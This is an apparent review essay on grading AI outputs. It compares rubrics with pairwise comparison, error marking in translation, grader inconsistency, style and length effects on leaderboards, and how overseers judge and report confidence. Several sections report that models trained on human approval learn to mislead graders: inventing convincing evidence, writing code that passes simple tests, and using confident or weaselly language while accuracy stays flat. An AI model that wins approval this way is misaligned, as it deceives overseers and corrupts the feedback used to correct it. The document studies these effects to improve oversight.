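Rubrics and error marking both divide grading into parts, but only a rubric specifies in advance what graders should look for. If a reply has a fault that the rubric's author didn't foresee, a grader may notice it but have nowhere to record it.

### Lawyers scoring and comparing legal work

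*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested rubric scoring against comparative judgement. The participants were 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. The 30 tasks came from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, and included drafting questions for a first client interview and revising an indemnification clause.

The researchers needed an answer key that neither method had produced, so they had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, write responses to each task at three levels of quality. The prompt asked for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions at each level, so two lawyers rarely saw the same document.

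Each lawyer alternated between the two methods from task to task. On a rubric task, the lawyer scored one output from each level against 2 to 26 criteria that legal experts had written for that task. Some criteria deducted points for faults such as invented facts. On a comparison task, the lawyer saw the three possible pairs of outputs and had to choose the better output in each pair, with no ties allowed.

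| Measure | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgements that favoured the higher-quality output (rubric ties count as half) | .669 | .542 |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgements on each task | .908 | .150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Comparison did better than rubric scoring on every measure, but the rank correlations make its advantage for individual lawyers' judgements look larger than it was. A single comparison was right about two times in three, 13 percentage points more often than a pair of rubric scores. The rank correlations pool many judgements, which turned this modest advantage into a large one.

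The 1,530 comparisons covered 90 combinations of task and pair of levels, or about 17 comparisons for each. If each judgement is independently right 66.9% of the time, the majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority is right only about 64% of the time. The actual results were similar. Pooled comparisons put two quality levels in the intended order 91% of the time, and pooled rubric scores did so 57% of the time. (The researchers averaged the rubric scores instead of counting votes, so the 64% figure is only a rough guide.)

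Pooling works this well only if the lawyers make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues note that adding graders will not correct a faulty rubric that they all share. The benefit of comparison therefore depends on how many people judge each item. A developer who has only one grader per output should expect a difference closer to the 13-point one.

### How much of the advantage was length

An excellent output typically had about twice as many words as an intermediate one, and the higher-quality output was the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. Someone who ignored the law and always picked the longer document would have scored far above the lawyers' 66.9%, so a high score on this answer key is weak evidence of good legal judgement.

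To see how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge new versions of 300 pairs they had judged before. The researchers kept the excellent output in each pair but regenerated the weaker one to reverse the difference in length. If the excellent output had been 400 words longer, the new weaker output was about 400 words longer instead. The lawyers had preferred the excellent output in 70.3% of the original pairs, but they preferred it in only 43.7% after the reversal.

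The researchers estimated the contribution of length with a simple model:

share preferring the excellent output before the reversal = 0.5 + Q + L

share preferring it after the reversal = 0.5 + Q − L

The two results imply that, of the original 20.3-percentage-point advantage over chance, 13.3 points are associated with length and 7.0 with everything else. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the advantage, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 44% to 94%.

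According to the model, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent output about 57% of the time if both outputs had been equally long. That is close to the rubrics' 54.2% success rate. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the 57% comes from a subset of lawyers and pairs, and the researchers did not repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed.

The lawyers may have been right to prefer longer documents. A longer memo may cover exceptions that a shorter one misses, and the regenerated outputs may have gained content as well as words. The model also assumes that being longer helps an output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. A fairer test would pad some outputs with repetition and shorten others without losing substance, then ask lawyers who had not seen the originals to compare them.

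### Why comparison beat the rubrics

Apart from length, at least three explanations are possible. Looking at whole documents may have let the lawyers use expertise they couldn't put into words, as Hammond would expect on an intuitive task. The rubrics may have been poor. Or differences may be easier to see when two documents are side by side.

Comparison had an advantage of only 5 percentage points among lawyers with at least 20 years in practice, but 19 points among those with four to seven years. The groups were small and the trend was uneven, but this is some evidence against unspoken expertise as the main reason for the advantage, since comparison should then have helped the most experienced lawyers most. Those lawyers also matched the intended order least often under both methods, perhaps because length impressed them less, though nobody tested this.

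AI graders showed the same pattern. All eight models that Yang and colleagues tested did better when comparing outputs than when scoring them with a rubric. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, favoured the higher-quality output 89% of the time when comparing and 47% of the time when scoring. This suggests that comparison can work better even without a human expert's intuition, although these models may have learned some human preferences in training.

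The second explanation has more support. When the researchers compared scores on individual criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties, because outputs of different quality earned the same points. For example, if a criterion is that a memo mentions a filing deadline, a bare mention earns full marks, and so does a careful discussion of the consequences. The better output scored higher in 13–14% of all comparisons, only slightly more often than it scored lower (11–12%).

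The rubrics seemed to cover relevant topics. In five that the researchers examined closely, 80% of the items related to one of the six dimensions of quality, mostly completeness. The criteria may have been too coarse to separate three competent documents, even if they would have exposed a bad one. If so, the result is weak evidence about rubrics meant to catch serious faults, which is often what an overseer needs.

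Yang and colleagues conclude that their design cannot separate these explanations. Even if comparison does recover quality better, a lawyer's choice does not show a developer what was wrong with the losing document, whereas a rubric score records which criteria the document failed. The developer can use that record to correct a model or defend a decision.

### Good and bad rubrics

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes a small experiment that isolates the effect of rubric quality on human graders. Two experienced annotators used a rubric to choose the better reply in each of 100 pairs of AI replies. They matched the accepted answer 92% of the time with rubrics written by people and 61% of the time with rubrics generated by the AI model Gemini. Guessing would give 50%.

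In both conditions the graders compared two replies and worked through a list of criteria, so neither ease of comparison nor a move from intuition to analysis can readily explain the 31-point gap. In lens model terms, the graders probably applied both kinds of rubric fairly consistently, but the generated rubrics reflected less knowledge of what made a reply good.

One of the benchmark's examples shows how a generated rubric can mislead. A user asks how much "120000 for 30 year" will amount to in savings, without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the reply to notice the missing rate and ask for it. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so a grader who followed it carefully would have chosen a reply that made up a 3% rate over a better one that asked the user a sensible question.

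The researchers compared rubrics generated by five methods with the human-written criteria. The generated rubrics included 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of their items matched no human criterion. Generating more rubrics for the same question did little to improve an AI grader's accuracy.

For each of the good rubrics, two annotators separately listed checks based on the user's request, without seeing either reply. A senior reviewer then merged their lists and removed subjective or inessential items. Most of the final rubrics had four to six yes-or-no checks. A developer could copy this procedure, but it takes much more work than asking a model for a checklist, and a busy oversight team may be unable to follow it.

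The human study had no condition without a rubric, so it doesn't show whether people graded worse with generated rubrics than with none. AI graders did slightly better with them. Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly 57% of the time without a rubric, 60% with one it had generated and 83% with a human-written one. Human graders might respond differently, since a person told to use a poor rubric may suppress a sound objection.

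Zhang and colleagues also chose their pairs very differently from Yang's group. They selected many in which the worse reply was much longer, better formatted or more confident in tone, whereas in Yang's legal study the longer reply was almost always the better one. Favoring longer replies therefore helps graders on the legal benchmark and hurts them on Zhang's, so a format could rank first on one and last on the other even if people used it equally carefully on both. Misleading cues may become more common in practice as developers train models to please graders, which makes the legal benchmark the less cautious guide.

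A rubric can also divide the wrong thing into parts. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked AI models to compare answers with a complete reference answer and label each one fully supported, partly supported or unsupported. Some answers stated only correct things but left out half of what the reference contained.

Claude Opus 4.6 graded a set of incomplete answers in three ways. It recognised 56% as incomplete when it listed the claims in each answer and checked them, 70% when it judged each answer as a whole with a reminder to consider completeness, and 95% when it listed the claims in the reference and checked whether the answer contained each one. Both kinds of list are analytical, but only a list of the reference's claims can reveal an omission.

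This experiment used only AI graders, and its labels defined quality mainly as completeness, but the same logic should apply to people. Someone who checks a safety plan sentence by sentence may confirm that every sentence is true and still miss that the plan ignores a major risk. A rubric for checking safety plans should start from a list of risks.

### Marking errors in translations

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has collected human grades of translations since 2006. Its history shows that researchers can easily confuse the effect of a grading format with the effect of the graders using it.

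In 2020, graders gave each translation a score from 0 to 100. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators regrade the leading entries by marking errors. The translators highlighted up to five errors per passage and recorded the type and severity of each. A major error usually counted for five points and a minor error for one.

In Chinese-to-English translation, WMT's crowd workers ranked a professional human translation last of nine entries. The translators who marked errors ranked it second of ten, behind only another human translation. The crowd workers' ranking had suggested that machines translated better than professionals, and error marking reversed that conclusion.

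However, a separate group of professional translators scored the same material on a scale from 0 to 6, and their rankings were almost identical to those from error marking. Crowd workers using the same scale ranked that human translation seventh. Changing the graders therefore mattered much more than changing the format. Qualified translators could rank the entries correctly with a single score, though error marking separated human from machine translations more clearly and showed what was wrong with each.

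*Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes two versions of error marking as the de facto gold standards at WMT. One is the detailed method used in the 2021 study. In the other, Error Span Annotation, graders skip the error types to save time and finish by giving a score from 0 to 100.

A more recent experiment again suggests that the grader and the time taken matter more than the format. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2025) regraded part of WMT's English-to-Russian material in two ways. Thirteen professional translators used a new protocol with more severity levels and separate scores for accuracy and fluency. A second group, fluent in English but not necessarily trained as translators, used almost the same protocol as WMT.

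| Graders | Median time per passage | Errors marked per passage |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's own | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| Second group, nearly the same protocol | 2.46 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators, new protocol | 6.31 minutes | 4.66 |

The second group marked five times as many errors as WMT's graders, using almost the same format. Since they also took more than four times as long, the study can't separate the effect of better qualifications from that of more time. The earlier experiments on reflection found little benefit from slowing down, but their participants mostly worked on short problems. Finding faults in a long text takes time because the grader has to read it closely.

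Some of the extra marks may record matters of taste, but the professionals' error totals statistically distinguished all eight translations from one another, while WMT's marks separated them into only four groups. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) found that expert grading improved when annotators revised an earlier set of marks instead of starting afresh.

### Comparing and marking errors together

A translation experiment comes closer than the legal study to separating comparison from analysis. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators grade the same material in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two translations without marking anything. The same three people graded each translation in every format,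 so differences in expertise can't explain the results.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation | .22 | .23 |
| Choosing between two translations | .24 | .24 |
| Marking errors in two translations side by side | .25 | .36 |

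Choosing the better of two translations produced about as much agreement as marking errors in one translation at a time. For English to German, combining comparison with error marking produced clearly more agreement than either alone. This suggests that comparison helps by giving graders something to analyse a translation against, rather than mainly by freeing them from analysis.

The marks also became more consistent. When two translations from Chinese contained the same error, translators marked the same words in both 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time if they saw them together. The rate also rose, to 47%, for translations they had not seen side by side, so practice at comparing may have made their standards more consistent. Familiarity with the material could also have helped.

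The researchers could not tell whether the side-by-side marks were more accurate, because they had no independent answer key. Simple choices cost about a third less than error marking. A developer who only needs to know which of two models is better could reasonably use simple choices and mark errors only in outputs that need diagnosis.

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to as many as four translations on one screen. Professional translators marked errors and scored every translation. With three translations on screen instead of one, the average time per passage fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. The average gap between two translators' scores for the same translation also fell, from 20 points to 17 on a 100-point scale.

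The translators also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per passage instead of 1.9. They may have stopped marking trivial faults or missed some real ones. If a grader's main job is to find every fault, a faster display that leads to fewer marks needs testing on passages with planted errors before adoption.

Earlier work on joint and separate evaluation suggests that an acceptable output could look bad beside a strong one. Zouhar and colleagues tested this with translations and found a consistent but very small drop in scores when a better translation was shown alongside. An output's position on the screen made little difference.

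They also tested a simpler change, which kept one translation on the screen but gave graders clearer instructions, a tutorial and a scale with descriptions of what the scores meant. The gap between two graders fell from 15.9 points to 13.4, and the errors marked per passage rose from 2.8 to 3.5. The changes were tested together, so the scale may not explain all of the improvement, but they improved agreement without any side-by-side comparison. WMT seems to be moving towards side-by-side grading. *Pearmut* (2026), which describes a tool for such work, lists the conference's 2026 findings under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

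### What graders read before they choose

Pairwise grading relies on people reading both replies and then comparing them. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tracked how people read the replies. The researchers blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of chatbot replies, so graders had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Three people from a pool of 300 recruited online judged each pair.

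Many graders seem to have made up their minds before they finished reading. They read the beginnings of replies but increasingly skipped words towards the end, and they skipped more of the reply they went on to reject. They re-read something in 54% of trials, returning to the reply they chose in 38% and to the one they rejected in 25%. Among those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen reply last.

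This looks more like forming an early preference and then checking it than like comparing two replies as wholes. It resembles the pattern Evans and Stanovich describe, in which a quick first answer stands unless further thought overturns it. But the mouse data record only where people looked, and someone who returns to a reply might be looking for a reason to reject it.

For oversight, the bigger worry is that graders skip the end of a reply. If a model gives sound advice for four paragraphs and then recommends something dangerous in the fifth, a grader may approve the reply without having read the dangerous part. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of replies. Developers could also plant faults near the end of some replies to measure how often graders miss them.

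Graders who agreed with each other re-read more, while those who disagreed switched more between the two replies and read slightly more slowly (338 milliseconds per word, against 315). The researchers interpret the switching as indecision. Discouraging it might not improve graders' judgement, because two replies of similar quality could cause both the hesitation and the disagreement. Like the study of junior doctors, these results suggest that slow grades shouldn't be assumed to be reliable. A developer could send items that cause a lot of switching to extra graders.

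Overall agreement was low, with an alpha of .25. The blurred display may have contributed by making reading slower and less natural. The graders were also ordinary online workers judging which reply was more "helpful", a word people can interpret in different ways.

### Graders who contradict themselves

Raters sometimes disagree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once in two public datasets used in alignment research. One person rated the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and a chatbot offered to help, 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

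That was an extreme case, but large differences were common. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 19.9% of similar pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful various requests were, the figure was 35.7%.

The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem, because the researchers judged that some similar requests differed in how harmful they were. Among those they considered equivalent, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. These results come from only three pairs of equivalent requests, so the exact percentages may not hold for other material.

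Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many such ratings don't reflect stable preferences. Some are what survey researchers call non-attitudes, answers people give when asked about something they have no real opinion on. Others are constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, one person gave a rating of 87, and later 54, to a chatbot's neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what came to mind first.

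Carelessness is a simpler explanation, but it is unlikely to explain all of the inconsistency. The researchers report that the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that it varied with the wording and type of content. However, someone can pass an attention check and still move a slider without much thought when the exchange is just a greeting.

Hammond's theory offers a related explanation, which is that graders apply their own standards inconsistently when a single score without clear anchors gives them no rule to follow. The datasets can't test this properly because they don't include the same people judging the same material with a rubric or by comparison. It is also unclear how a better format could improve the grading of the greeting, where there was hardly anything to judge. A "no opinion" button might be the most accurate way to record some graders'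 responses.

In PluriHarms, inconsistency did not cancel out across graders. The less consistent half of the graders rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent graders changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

The scale itself could explain part of this pattern. Someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter for consistency will tend to keep the strictest graders. Removing inconsistent graders may make a dataset stricter without making it more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether filtering improves the models trained on such data. Repeating a few items for every grader would still take little effort, and would let a developer estimate how much of the disagreement between graders comes from individual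 graders being inconsistent.

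## Persuasive outputs and overseers' confidence

A grader who applies a standard consistently can still be misled if the cues behind it no longer indicate quality. Readers learn that fluent, detailed and confident writing usually comes from someone who knows the subject, because it is hard to write that way without such knowledge. A language model can write that way on any subject, whether or not the content is right. Intuitions that worked well for grading human authors may therefore fail on AI outputs.

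Training on human approval can weaken these cues further. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It sounds assured in 50 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. A grader who approves every assured answer and rejects the rest judges 80 answers correctly. Training then rewards assurance until the model sounds assured in 55 of the right answers and 35 of the wrong ones, but the answers themselves stay the same. The same grader now approves 90 answers instead of 60, but judges only 60 correctly. A developer who saw only the approvals would think the model had improved greatly.

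### Assured wording and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether people miss more mistakes when text sounds confident. The researchers had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers themselves checked 300 examples of each error type.

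The crowdworkers reported too few factual errors overall, and they missed more of them in assertive texts. They also reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written without any instruction about tone, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks are not an unbiased standard. But general leniency among the crowdworkers can't explain why they trusted the assertive texts too much and were too suspicious of the cautious ones.

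Other crowdworkers rated the same texts for overall quality, and their ratings had a correlation of .68 with how assertive the texts sounded. This could mean assertiveness impressed them or that good texts tend to sound assertive. In a related experiment, factual errors lowered the overall rating much less than refusals to answer did.

Asking about specific errors did not fully solve the problem. When the researchers paired a reply with the wrong question, crowdworkers marked it as less factual, although its facts had not changed. A bad overall impression seems to have lowered the separate ratings, as the halo effect predicts. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that raters preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring each quality separately made AI judges more accurate but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' evaluations.

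### Graders before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) compared people's judgements of a model's outputs before and after the model was trained on human approval. In one task, 35 graders had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, after reading the model's argument for one of them. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

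The researchers used three different reward signals to train small models that are now old. The table gives the false approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that graders called right.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model based on people's verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model based on votes from a public leaderboard | 46.7% | 70.2% |
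| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised overall approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed how often the models were right. The graders put in at least as much effort after training as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training).

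The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easier to spot. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests a grader wrote.

Writing tests is an analytical method, so the trained models got past analytical checks as well as intuition. The graders' tests were mostly simple, and the reward had taught the models to pass simple tests. Any predictable check can lose its value in this way, including a rubric that a developer uses for both training and evaluation. Developers could hold back some checks from training to see whether the model does equally well on them.

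However, the training setup may have caused much of the effect. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports that the training code cut the reading passages very short. In about 86–88% of examples, the remaining text did not contain enough information to determine the answer, and the reward model was never given the passage. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and could increase its reward mainly by sounding plausible.

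Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems for the version based on leaderboard votes and switched to a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, though they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

The graders did approve more wrong outputs, but it is unclear how often ordinary training produces such outputs. Wen's group replied that they limited the information deliberately, because human supervisors often can't check long sources either. A competent developer would avoid those conditions on a reading test, but they may be unavoidable on the hardest oversight problems, where nobody can observe whether the work is right.

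### Evidence from newer models

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured how well raters judge an answer after reading the model's explanation. Their score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a rater who accepts everything gets only 50%. It also gives equal weight to answers that are easy to judge without the explanation and those that are hard.

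Researchers followed two small models through successive stages of training. One of them, Tulu 3.1, gave some wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that had seemed right without an explanation. Raters who read the explanation caught 72% of these mistakes before the model's preference training and 60% after it. In a comparison of seven models, including Qwen3 and Grok-4, the most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest scores.

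These results fit Wen's account, but the raters were AI models. In a check, 19 students judged maths answers correctly 83.6% of the time from the answer alone and 80.9% of the time with an explanation. The students' verdicts agreed only moderately with the AI raters'. The comparison of models has another weakness. Stronger models mostly fail on harder questions, so their mistakes would be harder to catch even if their explanations were no more persuasive.

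Adding new information reliably helped raters, but rewriting explanations as numbered steps or in simpler language did not. On maths problems, the score rose by 2 to 8 percentage points when the explanation showed where the model's other attempts disagreed. On factual questions, notes from a stronger model acting as fact-checker raised it by 3 to 9 points. An interface designer may therefore gain more by adding an independent check than by making an output easier to read.

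In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed 125 high school graduates DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult entrance-exam problems in science and maths. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
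| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their results support this better for the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, than for the full reasoning, which raised acceptance only of right answers. The full reasoning and the two-sided arguments produced the same overall accuracy (60.4%). Two-sided arguments look promising because they reduced acceptance of wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

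*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how training on human feedback changes a model's language. After training, more than 80% of replies earned the top satisfaction rating. On one of the paper's tests, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) became more common. This suggests that approval and misleading language can rise together, but the paper didn't measure how often the language fooled a careful grader. A direct test would have people judge a current frontier model before and after its preference training, but that evidence still seems to be missing.

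### Style in public votes

Public leaderboards provide far more data on style than laboratory studies do. Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a request, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from wins and losses. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added a term for style:

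probability that A beats B = σ(βA − βB + γ·d)

Here βA and βB are the two models' strengths, and d is the difference between their replies on a style feature such as length. γ measures how strongly votes depend on that feature, and the function σ converts the total into a probability. The full method uses several features, each with its own γ. If the two replies have the same style, d is zero and only the models' strengths affect the probability.

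Li and colleagues found that length had by far the largest effect. After they controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025). They found that very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and that an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking once they controlled for tone.

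A more recent study, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), analysed about 137,000 French votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government. When a reply exceeded its rival by one standard deviation on a feature, its estimated odds of winning were higher by 11% for bold text, 8% for length and 17% for variety of vocabulary.

These effects are small for a single vote, since an 11% increase in the odds raises the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to about 53%. But a model that uses a lot of bold text gains this advantage across many contests. When the researchers adjusted for all the style features together, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places in the ranking, and one version of Mistral Large fell 33.

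Neither leaderboard shows that the voters were wrong. Longer replies may be more complete, and bold headings can make a reply easier to use. The same ambiguity applies to the lawyers who favoured longer documents in JudgmentBench. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their adjusted ranking with independent tests and did not find that it measured capability better than the raw one. They recommend publishing both, so that readers can see how much a ranking depends on style.

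Developers can't avoid the problem just by using AI judges. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that AI judges prioritised style over factual accuracy and safety. *From Lists to Emojis* found that less than 1% biased data in training is enough to introduce a significant preference for a particular format. A few careless graders who all favour the same format could therefore have a disproportionate effect.

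### Longer explanations and higher confidence

Persuasive outputs also affect how sure people are. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the probability that the answer was correct. Across the main experiments, 301 people each judged 40 answers. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now several generations old.

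The explanations did little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants' confidence had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly above chance. The models' internal probabilities for their answers had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, but participants never saw them. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about likely mistakes that the models' ordinary explanations did not convey.

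In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. People were more confident after a long explanation than after a short one, but no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The difference was too small to show that long explanations made discrimination worse.

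When Steyvers and colleagues then selected the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's calibration and discrimination both improved. Their own answers did not become more accurate, perhaps because people who distrust the model's answer still need to know a better one.

Hedged wording can help only if the model's confidence indicates whether it is right. When Zhu's group reworded the explanations a model was least confident about, raters' scores usually rose by less than 2 percentage points, because the model's confidence did not identify its mistakes well enough. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that the confidence models state in their answers is largely independent of whether the answers are right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found current models overconfident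 on average, especially on hard tasks, where overseers most need a warning.

### Do graders know when they are right?

Few studies have tested this directly on AI outputs. In Palod's experiment, participants said whether they could solve each problem before seeing the AI's answer. Among those who saw no explanation, people who said they knew the solution judged the answer correctly 80% of the time, and those who said they couldn't solve it did so 47% of the time. Among those who saw the model's full reasoning, the figures were 64% and 59%. Plausible arguments may mislead people who know the subject, but the drop from 80% to 64% is uncertain because probably few participants in each group knew the solutions.

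Participants' sense that an explanation had helped was a poor guide to whether they had judged the answer correctly. Those who found the full reasoning helpful accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. Those who did not find it helpful accepted only 36% and judged 67% correctly. Confusing reasoning often accompanied wrong answers, so people benefited from distrusting it. Training that makes the reasoning clearer without improving the answers would remove this warning.

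Another recent result looks more encouraging, but it measures agreement, not accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), people and an AI judge each chose which of two stories was more similar to a third and rated their confidence. When the AI judge was most confident, highly confident people agreed with it 97% of the time and the least confident people about two-thirds of the time. High confidence may have marked easy items, or items where the same superficial similarity swayed both people and the AI judge.

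### Scoring confidence

Developers who have an answer key can score overseers' confidence with the Brier score, as the forecasting tournament did. The score is the squared difference between an overseer's confidence in a verdict, expressed as a probability, and the outcome, which is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. It runs from 0 (best) to 1, while the tournament's version ran from 0 to 2.

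Suppose two graders are each right on 7 of 10 items. One always says 90%, and the other always says 70%. Their average scores are:

- always 90%: 0.7 × (0.1)² + 0.3 × (0.9)² = 0.25
- always 70%: 0.7 × (0.3)² + 0.3 × (0.7)² = 0.21

The second grader scores better because 70% matches the success rate. But neither grader discriminates, since each gives the same number to right and wrong verdicts. Suppose another grader gets the same seven items right and reports 90% confidence on those and 60% on the other three. Their score is 0.7 × (0.1)² + 0.3 × (0.6)², or about 0.12, even though 60% is much too high for verdicts that are all wrong.

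The Brier score therefore rewards both calibration and discrimination, and a developer should report each separately.

### Asking graders how sure they are

A percentage is the easiest form of confidence to score, because a developer can compare it directly with the grader's success rate. Verbal scales, such as the one Shi and colleagues used, may feel more natural, but two graders may use "fairly confident" for quite different chances of being right. A developer can still test whether graders are right more often when they choose higher labels, and can use checked items to estimate a particular grader's success rate at each label.

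Developers who don't ask graders how confident they are have to rely on indirect signs, such as disagreement between graders or different answers to a repeated item. Not asking saves time and avoids false precision, but developers then don't learn when a grader knows a verdict was a guess. None of these grading studies randomly assigned people to different confidence scales, so they can't show which method works best or whether asking about confidence changes the verdict.

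Payment can distort the confidence that graders report. Wen and colleagues paid their programming graders $9 for a correct verdict with 100% confidence and $1 for a wrong one. A verdict with 75% confidence earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and "unsure" earned $2. A grader who was 75% sure would therefore earn $7.00 on average by claiming certainty and $3.50 by reporting 75%. Even a grader with no idea would average $5 by guessing and claiming certainty. The researchers wanted to discourage graders from choosing "unsure", and they warn against treating the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

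A scoring rule is proper if people get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The Brier score is proper. Under it, a grader who is 75% sure expects a penalty of 0.19 for saying 75% and 0.25 for saying 100%. Developers who pay graders for confidence ratings should base the bonus on a proper rule and explain to graders that honest ratings earn the most on average.

### Feedback and weighting

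Feedback could teach graders how often they are right at each level of confidence. The first grader in the Brier example might learn to say 70% instead of 90%, which would lower the score from 0.25 to 0.21. A developer could get the same improvement without training by replacing every "90%" from that grader with 70%. Discrimination is harder to improve, because the grader has to learn which cues go with mistakes.

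Direct tests of such training on people who grade AI outputs are hard to find. The forecasters who received regular accuracy scores did well, but they were also accountable for different things than the comparison group. Graders might also need retraining whenever a new model more often sounds confident when it is wrong.

The evidence on weighting labels by confidence has a similar gap, though the statistical case for weighting is simple. Suppose one grader approves an output with 90% confidence and two others reject it with 60% confidence each. If approval and rejection were equally likely to be right beforehand, the graders' errors are independent, and their confidence is accurate, the odds in favour of approval are 9 to 2.25. Approval then has an 80% chance of being right, even though most of the graders rejected the output.

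If the first grader is right only 60% of the time when claiming 90%, approval has a 40% chance of being right, and weighting by confidence would overturn a majority verdict that was more likely to be correct. Persuasive outputs make this error more likely. After the model's training, graders on Wen's reading task approved more of the wrong arguments with complete confidence, so weighting by confidence would have given the most persuasive mistakes extra influence on the next round of training.

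Until someone tests weighting verdicts by confidence in AI grading, developers could use confidence more cautiously. They could send low-confidence verdicts to a second grader and recheck a random sample of high-confidence ones. The sample would show whether high-confidence verdicts are still as accurate as they were with earlier models.

When people disagree because their values differ, low confidence and split votes may not be errors. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proposes training AI graders to predict the distribution of human preferences instead of a single correct label. If 60% of people prefer one reply, the AI grader should give it a probability of 60%. This preserves real disagreement, but if most people prefer a reply only because it is longer, the AI grader will learn that preference too.

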